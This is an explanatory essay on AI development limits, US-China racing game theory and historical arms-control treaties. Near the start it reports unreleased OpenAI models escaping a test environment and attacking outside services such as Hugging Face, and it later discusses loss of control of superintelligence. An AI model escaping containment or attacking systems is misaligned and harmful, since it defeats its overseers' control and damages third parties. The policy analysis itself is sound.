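# Why governments and AI companies accept limits on AI development they would rather avoid

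## What limits are being proposed, and what would each party lose by accepting them?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. They train each model on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the computing power these chips supply, called compute, by the number of chips or by the total number of calculations in a training run (floating-point operations, or FLOP).

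Demands to restrict AI development grew louder in the summer of 2026. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but smaller incidents, according to a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, on AI systems that do AI research. The proposed remedies range from a hotline between governments to a worldwide halt. All of them are limits, meaning binding or promised restrictions on building or releasing AI systems.

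The United States is the leader in AI capability and China is the laggard. Neither trusts the other much, so most of the stricter proposals also call for verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. So far the two governments have agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, in a 2024 accord described in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In September 2026 they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's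 name for AI).

### From a hotline to a halt

The mildest proposal is an incident channel, which would bind only governments, and only to tell each other when an AI system has gone dangerously wrong. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Each side would give up secrecy, since a government that admits an agent got loose also reveals something about what its companies have built. In mid-November the channel was still not operating and senior officials were relying on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine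 partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Disclosure rules and outside audits bind the companies. IFP wants developers to publish what they know about how much of their own research AI now does, and wants Congress to legislate on incident reports, risk management and whistleblower protection. Companies would mainly lose trade secrets, and they take that loss seriously. McBride and Thierer (2025) point out in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that when the first government AI safety institutes asked for early access to models, companies refused to hand over technology they had invested heavily in.

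Testing a model before release delays sales and so reduces revenue. In the United States this testing is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 created a process for developers to share models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Compulsory testing would give officials a say over the launch date. Companies have already lost some control over when they can sell their models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A company in that position loses weeks of sales, and may also lose customers to competitors that aren't under the same rule.

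Another proposed limit concerns AI research itself. Developers increasingly use their own models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next models, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that they did not ask for a pause, and they left "pace" undefined. Under IFP's attempt at a definition, regulators would identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold. Past that threshold, they would give companies incentives to move chips and staff out of that research and into safety work or into spreading the models they already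 have.

A developer that accepted such a limit would give up what may be its fastest route to a better model, and a country might go without some growth and some cures for a time. It is hard to say how much they would lose. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its recent models have started a steeper trend in capability, but the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP thinks that a "paced" field could still move much faster than today's.

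Caps on training compute are much harsher. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban any system, civilian or military, that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and would start regulation at 10²¹. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) keeps the same ceiling but would require approval and monitoring only above 10²². Developers passed that ceiling some time ago. By the 2025 paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones at that scale. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

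A cap of this kind also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 81 times less in four years, or roughly 10²² FLOP. They therefore also want to forbid research into better algorithms for general AI, which would extend the limits from data centres to what individual scientists may work on. They support these limits but acknowledge that accepting them would mean forgoing useful AI, ceding the American lead, exposing sensitive information through inspections, and causing losses for industry and the financial markets.

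Their cap is a means to the strictest limit, a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They would keep it in place for decades if necessary. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill with the same aim. The American bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Accepting a halt would require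 a firm whose stated goal is to build superintelligence to give up that goal, and a government to give up the hope of a decisive military and economic advantage.

### Three kinds of reluctance

Almost all parties with something to lose from these proposals are reluctant to accept them, but their reasons differ, and so does what might persuade them.

Some parties want no limits. At UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, countries agreed to spend two more years discussing weapons that choose their own targets, but made no binding commitments. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and that both countries want a "freer hand" to develop such weapons. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead with AI at full speed, according to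 The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Fewer parties reject all limits than the speeches suggest. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", but Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports that he is open to "reasonable" rules that would not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", so his objection is to the cost of the rules.

Others want limits on their rivals. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and IFP recommends tightening the restrictions expressly to lengthen the American lead, which it argues would give Washington more time to deal with the risks. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser,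 later told the Los Angeles Times that China naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

Some parties would welcome limits but fear being the only one to keep them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the mood among American developers: "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." The fear has some basis, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

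A party with this last worry should sign once it can see that the others are complying. Verification will do little for a government that wants its rival bound and itself free; that government has to be offered a trade or forced into one. In public, however, these positions sound alike. A company that wants no rules can safely say it would accept rules that bound everyone if it is confident that nobody will ever write them. One rough test is whether the company will put money and staff into the tools needed to verify compliance with universal rules.

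### Why dislike does not settle the matter

Suppose a landlord raises a tenant's rent from $1,000 a month to $1,150. The cheapest similar flat costs $1,100 a month, and moving would cost $1,200, or $100 a month spread over a year. Leaving would therefore cost her $1,200 a month, so she signs the lease, though she resents the increase. If her sister offered her a spare room for $900 a month, she would turn down the same lease. She dislikes the increase equally in both cases, and only her outside option, what she can expect if she does not sign, has changed.

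She resents the new rent because she compares it with the old one, which is no longer available. Governments and companies likewise dislike a limit if it would leave them worse off than they are today, but they will refuse it only if it would leave them worse off than they would be without an agreement. Today's situation may not last either way. Without an agreement, the United States faces a continued race with China and any accidents that come with it, and a developer may face another suspended release. Anthropic and OpenAI lost control of their own launch dates in 2026 without having signed anything, so a fixed testing procedure with deadlines could seem a small loss by comparison.

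A party's outside options also depend on what others do, which the example of the flat leaves out. Washington finds a treaty more attractive if it expects China to race hard and do well than if it expects China to fall behind.

### The case for staying out

McBride and Thierer argued against AI safety treaties on the law and security site *Lawfare* in January 2025, and many American policymakers hold some form of their view. They say the United States leads in AI and so stands to gain more from it than anyone else, and that other governments, including some that build no AI, want a say in how it uses that advantage. If the United States accepts limits, they argue, its rivals will use the time to catch up or pull ahead, because states cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and illiberal states will never consider themselves bound. China had just declined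 to sign even a nonbinding blueprint on military AI. They also argue that no one could catch violators. Inspectors can look for the scarce, bulky or expensive parts that nuclear weapons need, but checking an AI model would take deep access to proprietary code and data, which no company or government is likely to grant. McBride and Thierer favor dialogue but oppose binding constraints, so they would presumably accept an incident channel.

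Newer evidence weakens one of McBride and Thierer's supporting claims. They cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, but IFP now points to models that design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. Their point about cheating has held up better. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training still needs thousands of costly chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors have something physical to count. But they concede that inspections would leak secrets, and that counting chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Both sides broadly expect checking to get harder, which McBride and Thierer take as a reason not to sign an agreement and Scher and colleagues take as a reason to sign one soon.

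The other reply is that racing is dangerous too. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile lead should run, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. For example, if losing would hurt nine times as much as winning would help, and cancelling would leave both runners no better or worse off, the race is worth running only for someone with a better than 90 per cent chance of winning.

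Whether the argument from the American lead survives this objection depends on how big the lead is. Goldstein and Salib accept that in some races each step ahead is worth more than the one before, and that a side already well in front should then push harder. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

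Losing to China is only one of the dangers, though. If a developer loses control of a very capable system, the country that built it suffers along with everyone else, even if it finished first. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop. IFP is more guarded, calling the risks hard to evaluate but plausible. A lead helps against this danger mainly by giving the leader time, and only if the leader is prepared to slow down and use it. IFP argues for tighter chip controls on these grounds, which gives Beijing one more reason to suspect a trap.

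## When does a self-interested rival prefer mutual restraint to a race?

The two runners in Goldstein and Salib's footrace can agree to call it off, but governments choose separately, and each has to guess what the other will do. A small game with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters.

Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning a race is worth 100 to a state and losing one is worth −50. If both pause, each gets 20, which represents the benefits of the AI it already has and the relief of not facing a rival with a decisive lead. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both at −500. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

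If both states race and there is no catastrophe, each can expect the average of 100 and −50, which is 25. With a probability p of a catastrophe worth −500, the expected value becomes 25(1 − p) − 500p, or 25 − 525p. By the same method, racing alone is worth 100 − 600p, and pausing while the other side races is worth −50 − 450p. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state at three levels of risk.

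| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Both pause | Both race | Race while the other pauses | Pause while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 22.4 | 97 | −52.3 |
| 5% | 20 | −1.3 | 70 | −72.5 |
| 20% | 20 | −80 | −20 | −140 |

When the risk is 0.5 per cent, each state expects slightly more from a race than from a pact, so the two have nothing to negotiate. This stays true until the risk reaches 5/525, or just under 1 per cent.

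At a 5 per cent risk, both states would rather pause together than race together. But a state that expects its rival to pause gets 70 by racing and only 20 by pausing, and a state that expects its rival to race loses 1.3 by racing and 72.5 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. This prisoner's dilemma lasts until the risk, p, reaches about 13.3 per cent, when the payoff from racing alone (100 − 600p) falls to the 20 that each state gets from mutual restraint.

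Above that line, the danger is great enough that a state no longer gains by breaking a pact to pause. At 20 per cent, breaking the pact lowers its payoff from 20 to −20. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because it gets −80 by racing and −140 by pausing. This is an assurance game, in which both pausing and both racing are stable and each state wants to do whatever the other does.

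### How much trust is enough

Two states can therefore end up in a race that neither wants. When a state arms to make itself safer, it makes its rivals less safe, and they arm in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Robert Jervis developed the idea in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones, according to the summary in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). This is true of AI, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to design drugs or cyberweapons.

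Later writers disagree about which game the security dilemma is. *The Tragedy of Productivity* treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites the same article by Jervis for what it calls a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. The difference matters because governments in a prisoner's dilemma need something that leaves a cheater worse off, while in an assurance game they only need enough confidence in each other.

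Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is already an assurance game. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and act above all to survive. If both are true, they argue, rivals have good reason to attack the leading project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. The few people in charge of the system could also use it to seize power at home. A government that cares about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds such a system.

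In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. A state should then pause if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will pause too, so even fairly unreliable verification would be enough. But Katzke and Futerman chose these numbers to illustrate their argument and did not derive them from estimates of the danger. In the invented game above, a state must be about 86 per cent sure that its rival will pause when the risk is 15 per cent, 60 per cent sure when it is 20 per cent, and 34 per cent sure when it is 30 per cent. Both sets of numbers support Katzke and Futerman's more general point that the worse a race looks, the less certainty a government needs before it signs. Neither set shows how much certainty inspectors could provide.

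### Who asks for a freeze

If the two states are no longer level and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning when both race, mutual racing is worth 70 − 570p to the leader and −20 − 480p to the laggard. The leader then prefers mutual restraint only when the risk p exceeds 50/570, or about 8.8 per cent, while the laggard prefers it even at zero risk. At a risk of 5 per cent, the leader expects 41.5 from the race and would reject the pact, while the laggard expects −44 and would accept it.

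In this game, whoever is behind calls for a freeze first, and the leader will suspect that the laggard mainly wants to stop the leader from winning. The laggard's enthusiasm also proves little about whether it would comply, because at any risk below 13.3 per cent it would do even better by signing and then racing alone.

In Switzerland in 2024, by contrast, the United States was ahead and raised the danger, and China suspected a trap. One reason for the difference may be that the game assumes a freeze is worth 20 to both sides, while a freeze that preserves an American lead might be worth much less to China.

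Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model in which this matters a great deal. Two states each race or pause, and the result depends on five quantities:

- the gap in capability between them;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
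- uncertainty about the technology, σ, which makes the better-placed state less sure of winning;
- the level of safety, s, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, meaning a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins.

A pause in this model is a delay to get safety right. Someone still wins afterwards, probably the leader. On the scale of the invented game, with W at 1, a mutual pause would be worth 70 to a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning and −20 to the laggard.

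A state will keep a mutual pause if C is at least

W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1,

where B = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed a state gains by cutting corners. Take a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1). Two evenly matched states will both keep the pause if catastrophe costs more than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth. With an 80 per cent leader, the formula gives about 0.04 for the leader and 3.1 for the laggard. The leader hardly needs to fear catastrophe at all, since it gives up so little by slowing down. The laggard gives up its best chance of overtaking.

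The catastrophe in the invented game has a C of 3 on this scale, because it is three times as far below losing as winning is above losing. Two evenly matched states would therefore keep a pact in either model. But the laggard, which welcomed a freeze at any level of risk in the invented game, would narrowly refuse one in Roussel and colleagues' model. They call this result "Subversion", in which a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

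Who proposes a freeze therefore depends on whether it would preserve the leader's advantage. A leader can comfortably propose a safety pause after which everyone resumes in the same order, while a rival that is behind has more reason to propose a permanent ban or a share in whatever the leader builds. China's suspicion in 2024 makes sense if it expected to be offered such a pause, though one conversation is weak evidence.

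Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium is possible under a wider range of conditions when the prize is smaller or the technology less certain. For evenly matched states, either cutting the prize W to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers the required C from 1.6 to about 0.8. They conclude from this, and from signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than most people assume.

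Their model assumes that there are only two states, that each chooses once, and that each government acts as a single decision-maker. The 15 per cent figure is also a judgement. In the surveys they cite, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of disasters on this scale at 10 per cent or more, but this does not establish the risk of any particular race. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. These limitations do not affect the algebra, but they are a reason to check the inputs carefully.

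### When the choice comes round again

Governments do not usually choose once. They can revise their AI policy every year, and repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the two level states play the first game again and again at a risk of 5 per cent, and treat the payoffs as yearly. Each promises to pause as long as the other does, and to race for ever once the other has raced. A state that cheats gets 70 instead of 20, a gain of 50, in the year it cheats. In every later year it gets −1.25 instead of 20, a loss of 21.25. Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, the value a government puts today on one unit of benefit next year. Restraint holds if

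21.25 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 50,

which works out at δ ≥ 50/71.25, or about 0.70. A government that values next year's benefits at 70 per cent of this year's or more should keep the pact, provided it expects the other side to catch it if it cheats. That isn't a demanding standard, since it allows a discount rate of up to about 43 per cent a year.

But the calculation assumes that the cheated state can retaliate. If racing alone produces a decisive win, the loser cannot race back later, and the winner keeps its prize for good. Cheating then yields an expected 70 a year for ever, compared with 20 for keeping the pact, so even a very patient state does better by cheating. Breakout, which means leaving a pact to seize a decisive lead, is therefore much more tempting with superintelligence than with, say, tariffs.

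Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, study the same difficulty for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the economic and military tasks that people can. Their countries choose between careful and accelerated development, so restraint delays the prize without giving it up. First place is worth A and second place B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a hurried one, and if either hurries both pay a cost c. In a single round, careful development is stable if

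c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a careful country beats a hurrying one 30 per cent of the time, hurrying gains a country 16 on average. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 16 and an assurance game (RAND's term is coordination game) if it is above 16.

In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, with the same chance of arrival in every round. Until then, both earn returns from ordinary AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, these returns matter most, and countries that punish cheating can sustain careful development as long as it earns them more in the meantime than mutual haste would. It is not obvious that it does, and a government watching its AI companies' sales might well think that haste earns more. As the chance of AGI arriving in the next round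 approaches certainty, the condition for sustaining careful development approaches the one for a single round.

An agreement that rests on the threat of retaliation should be easiest to keep while AGI looks distant, and hardest when a government believes the next training run might produce it. Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI arriving stays constant and leave a changing chance to later work. In practice it is unlikely to stay constant, and negotiators would do well to plan for that.

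### Whose danger is it?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models geopolitical competition as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's welfare in the model is its own AI capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's, with no term for catastrophe. More capability therefore raises a country's welfare whatever its rival does, so each country is always better off racing.

They take the risks of AI seriously, and much of their paper concerns firms that release systems without proper checks because the firms keep the profits while society bears the risk of disaster. But their geopolitical model doesn't count a disaster as a loss to the government. Katzke and Futerman do count it, and they get an assurance game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions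 for cooperation. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether governments treat the danger as their own loss, which game theory can't settle.

Both governments also have to recognise the danger. Suppose one state puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The more worried state would keep a pact, but the other would see a prisoner's dilemma and break it. If the worried state knows this, it will race too. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to share information about the risks, so that each knows what the other believes.

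Roussel and colleagues do cite evidence that fear is growing, including a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration 28 countries signed that year at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the American public. It is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, or of what either government would give up out of fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

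Even a government that takes the danger seriously may race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers China building superintelligence as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control, so it builds because that risk is smaller. If an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back, even though it thought the technology just as dangerous as before.

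### The size of the prize

In the invented game, halving the value of winning from 100 to 50 lowers the risk at which the game becomes an assurance game from 13.3 to about 5.5 per cent. Tripling the value from 100 to 300 raises that risk to 35 per cent. Anyone who expects the winner to dominate the world will therefore be hard to persuade to stop.

Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute over how much the winner of a race would gain. Some analysts expect superintelligence to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that winning would allow complete domination. Dung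 also helped develop the moratorium model, so these works are not independent.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner gains a decisive advantage only if its system improves extremely fast, because a gradual improvement in military power would give other states time to catch up or interfere. They also expect a system that improves this fast to be the hardest to control. If they are right, anyone who raises their estimate of the prize should also raise their estimate of the risk. But they do not say by how much, and the case for restraint depends on that figure. In the invented game with a prize of 300, for example, the players would still face a prisoner's dilemma if the risk rose to 25 per cent.

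### Living with second place

Making defeat more bearable reduces how much a state must trust its rival before it prefers to pause, provided the risk of catastrophe is above the 13.3 per cent threshold. It does not change the threshold, which comes from comparing mutual restraint with racing while the rival pauses, because the state is not defeated in either case. At a risk of 20 per cent, a state that values defeat at −50 must be 60 per cent sure that its rival will pause. If it values defeat at 0, it needs to be 50 per cent sure, and if it considers defeat as bad as the catastrophe, it needs to be 86 per cent sure.

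Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses the bleakest case, in which first place is worth a great deal, second place is worth roughly nothing, and the rival is already racing. Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe then has no effect on the decision, because it falls on both states whether or not the second one races. In the invented game, at a risk of 20 per cent, racing against a rival that races is worth −80 and pausing is worth −140. Both figures include the same expected loss of 100 from catastrophe. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, they would be −980 and −1,040, and racing would still be better by 60.

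States in this position race at an expected loss, and Tan calls the conditions under which they do so the "suicide region". The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because more races carry an expected loss while the incentive to enter them stays the same. Tan therefore expects that even a serious accident would not stop the race. Tan's remedies are to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, or to make the winner share the prize.

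This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who find that restraint is stable when the shared danger is great enough. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the countries in their model choose before a race has begun, while those in Tan's are already in one. Both results are possible in an assurance game, where the shared danger can hold a pact together but doesn't restrain a state that is sure its rival is racing.

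Tan's cancellation depends on the danger being as great with one racer as with two, but a state with no rival chasing it might take more care. If the risk is 30 per cent when both race and 10 per cent when only one does, racing against a rival that also races is worth −132.5 and pausing is worth −95, so a state should pause even if its rival carries on. The model in Roussel and colleagues allows for something similar, because a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely. For two evenly matched states in their winner-takes-all case, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does once C exceeds about 8.9.

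A government that is racing only because its rival is would slow down if the rival did, but one that wants superintelligence for its own sake would not. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States is still in the position Abraham and colleagues describe, where neither side has committed to racing, and an American sprint could put both countries in the position Tan describes.

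## Why did rival powers sign treaties limiting their own weapons?

Governments had to choose between racing and restraint long before AI, and several times they agreed on arms limits with countries they thought they might have to fight. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained why in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They started from the claim that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition", as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). They argued that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, making the arms competition cheaper and less dangerous, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

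A government can have all three interests without trusting its rival. Arms control also doesn't have to mean fewer arms, as Schelling pointed out in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961). Missiles in submarines, for example, are hard to destroy in a surprise attack. A treaty that let both sides build more of them could make war less likely, because neither side would feel it had to fire first or lose its weapons.

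### Battleships that nobody could afford

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build battleships to compete with one another. Britain still had the strongest navy, but President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 building plan would have added more than 50 major warships to the American fleet and put it ahead (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington and proposed a ten-year halt to battleship building. The three powers signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922.

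They agreed to abandon their building programmes for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), to keep their fleets under fixed ceilings, and to build no replacement heavier than 35,000 tons. The table's ceilings for capital ships come from the official text published in 1924 by Britain's foreign ministry (now the FCDO), and those for aircraft carriers come from Somogyi and Blanton.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
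|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Britain had to accept naval equality with the United States after generations of supremacy. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, had sworn to pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas. But British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and even newspapers that normally supported the navy demanded cuts. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, British leaders concluded that without an agreement, Britain would need "overwhelming expenditure" to keep the Americans from outbuilding it. Lloyd George also feared that a naval race would provoke the United States into demanding harsh terms on Britain's war debts.

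Britain could have saved money by building fewer ships on its own, but the Americans might then have pulled ahead. It needed a treaty to cut spending without that risk. Britain accepted equality, though it had enjoyed supremacy, because it expected to fall to second place if the race went on.

Japan's position was weaker. Its naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, when the navy took almost a third of the national budget and the economy shrank by more than 8 per cent. Somogyi and Blanton write that Japan bitterly opposed both the tonnage ratio and the restrictions on its expansion in the Pacific. But Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had championed the build-up, admitted that the country could not sustain it. He also recognised that the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington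 Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage, and an open race against a much richer country would probably have left it with less.

The United States seemed to need a treaty least, since it could outbuild every other power. But it was also in a recession, and voters had just rejected Wilson's party and his plans for the fleet. Hughes may have won limits on other navies partly by giving up some ships that Congress would never have paid for.

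Each delegation also tried to keep the ships it had already paid for. Under the compromise described by Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, the Americans finished two ships that were more than 90 per cent complete, and the British, who had none under construction, were allowed to build two.

The ceilings on battleships pushed the competition into other kinds of ship. The powers converted half-built hulls into aircraft carriers, for which they had plenty of unused tonnage allowance, and built cruisers and submarines, which had no ceiling. A conference in 1927 failed to close this gap, and a treaty in 1930 closed part of it. By 1934 Japan had invaded Manchuria, no longer wanted the limits, and gave notice that it would not renew them.

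### Who disarms first?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of its existing ones, but only after a system of international control was working. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

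Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and would work out controls separately. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent, which never came, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

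Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and hand its atomic work to an authority in which it expected America's friends to hold a majority, while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs, its main advantage over the larger Soviet army in Europe, with no way to check that the Soviet Union was not secretly building its own. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have known how to make more, so it could have rearmed sooner than anyone else.

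The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better order of steps. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and historians still argue about whether either government wanted an agreement. But the dispute over which side must act first is likely to return with AI. A freeze on training would leave the leader with the models it had already trained and the staff who know how to train better ones, much as Baruch's plan left the United States with its bombs. If the leader had to delete its models first, it would have to trust its rivals to keep their promises. Dividing the exchange into many small steps would reduce what each side risks at each step, though one side would still have to go first.

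### Keeping what you have

By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers, so the two sides could stop at the same time. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the ABM Treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at about 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet missiles on submarines, more than either side then had, provided they retired older launchers to make room.

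The United States could accept the lower numbers because it gave up very little by doing so. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the United States had no new land-based launchers under construction, while the Soviet Union was allowed to finish the ones it was building. The agreement also left out bombers, where the Americans were ahead, and did little to restrict improvements to missiles. The United States had begun to put several warheads on a single missile and aim each at a different target, so it could add warheads without adding launchers.

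SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979, followed the same pattern. It required cuts in launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985. With the cruise missiles allowed on bombers included, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

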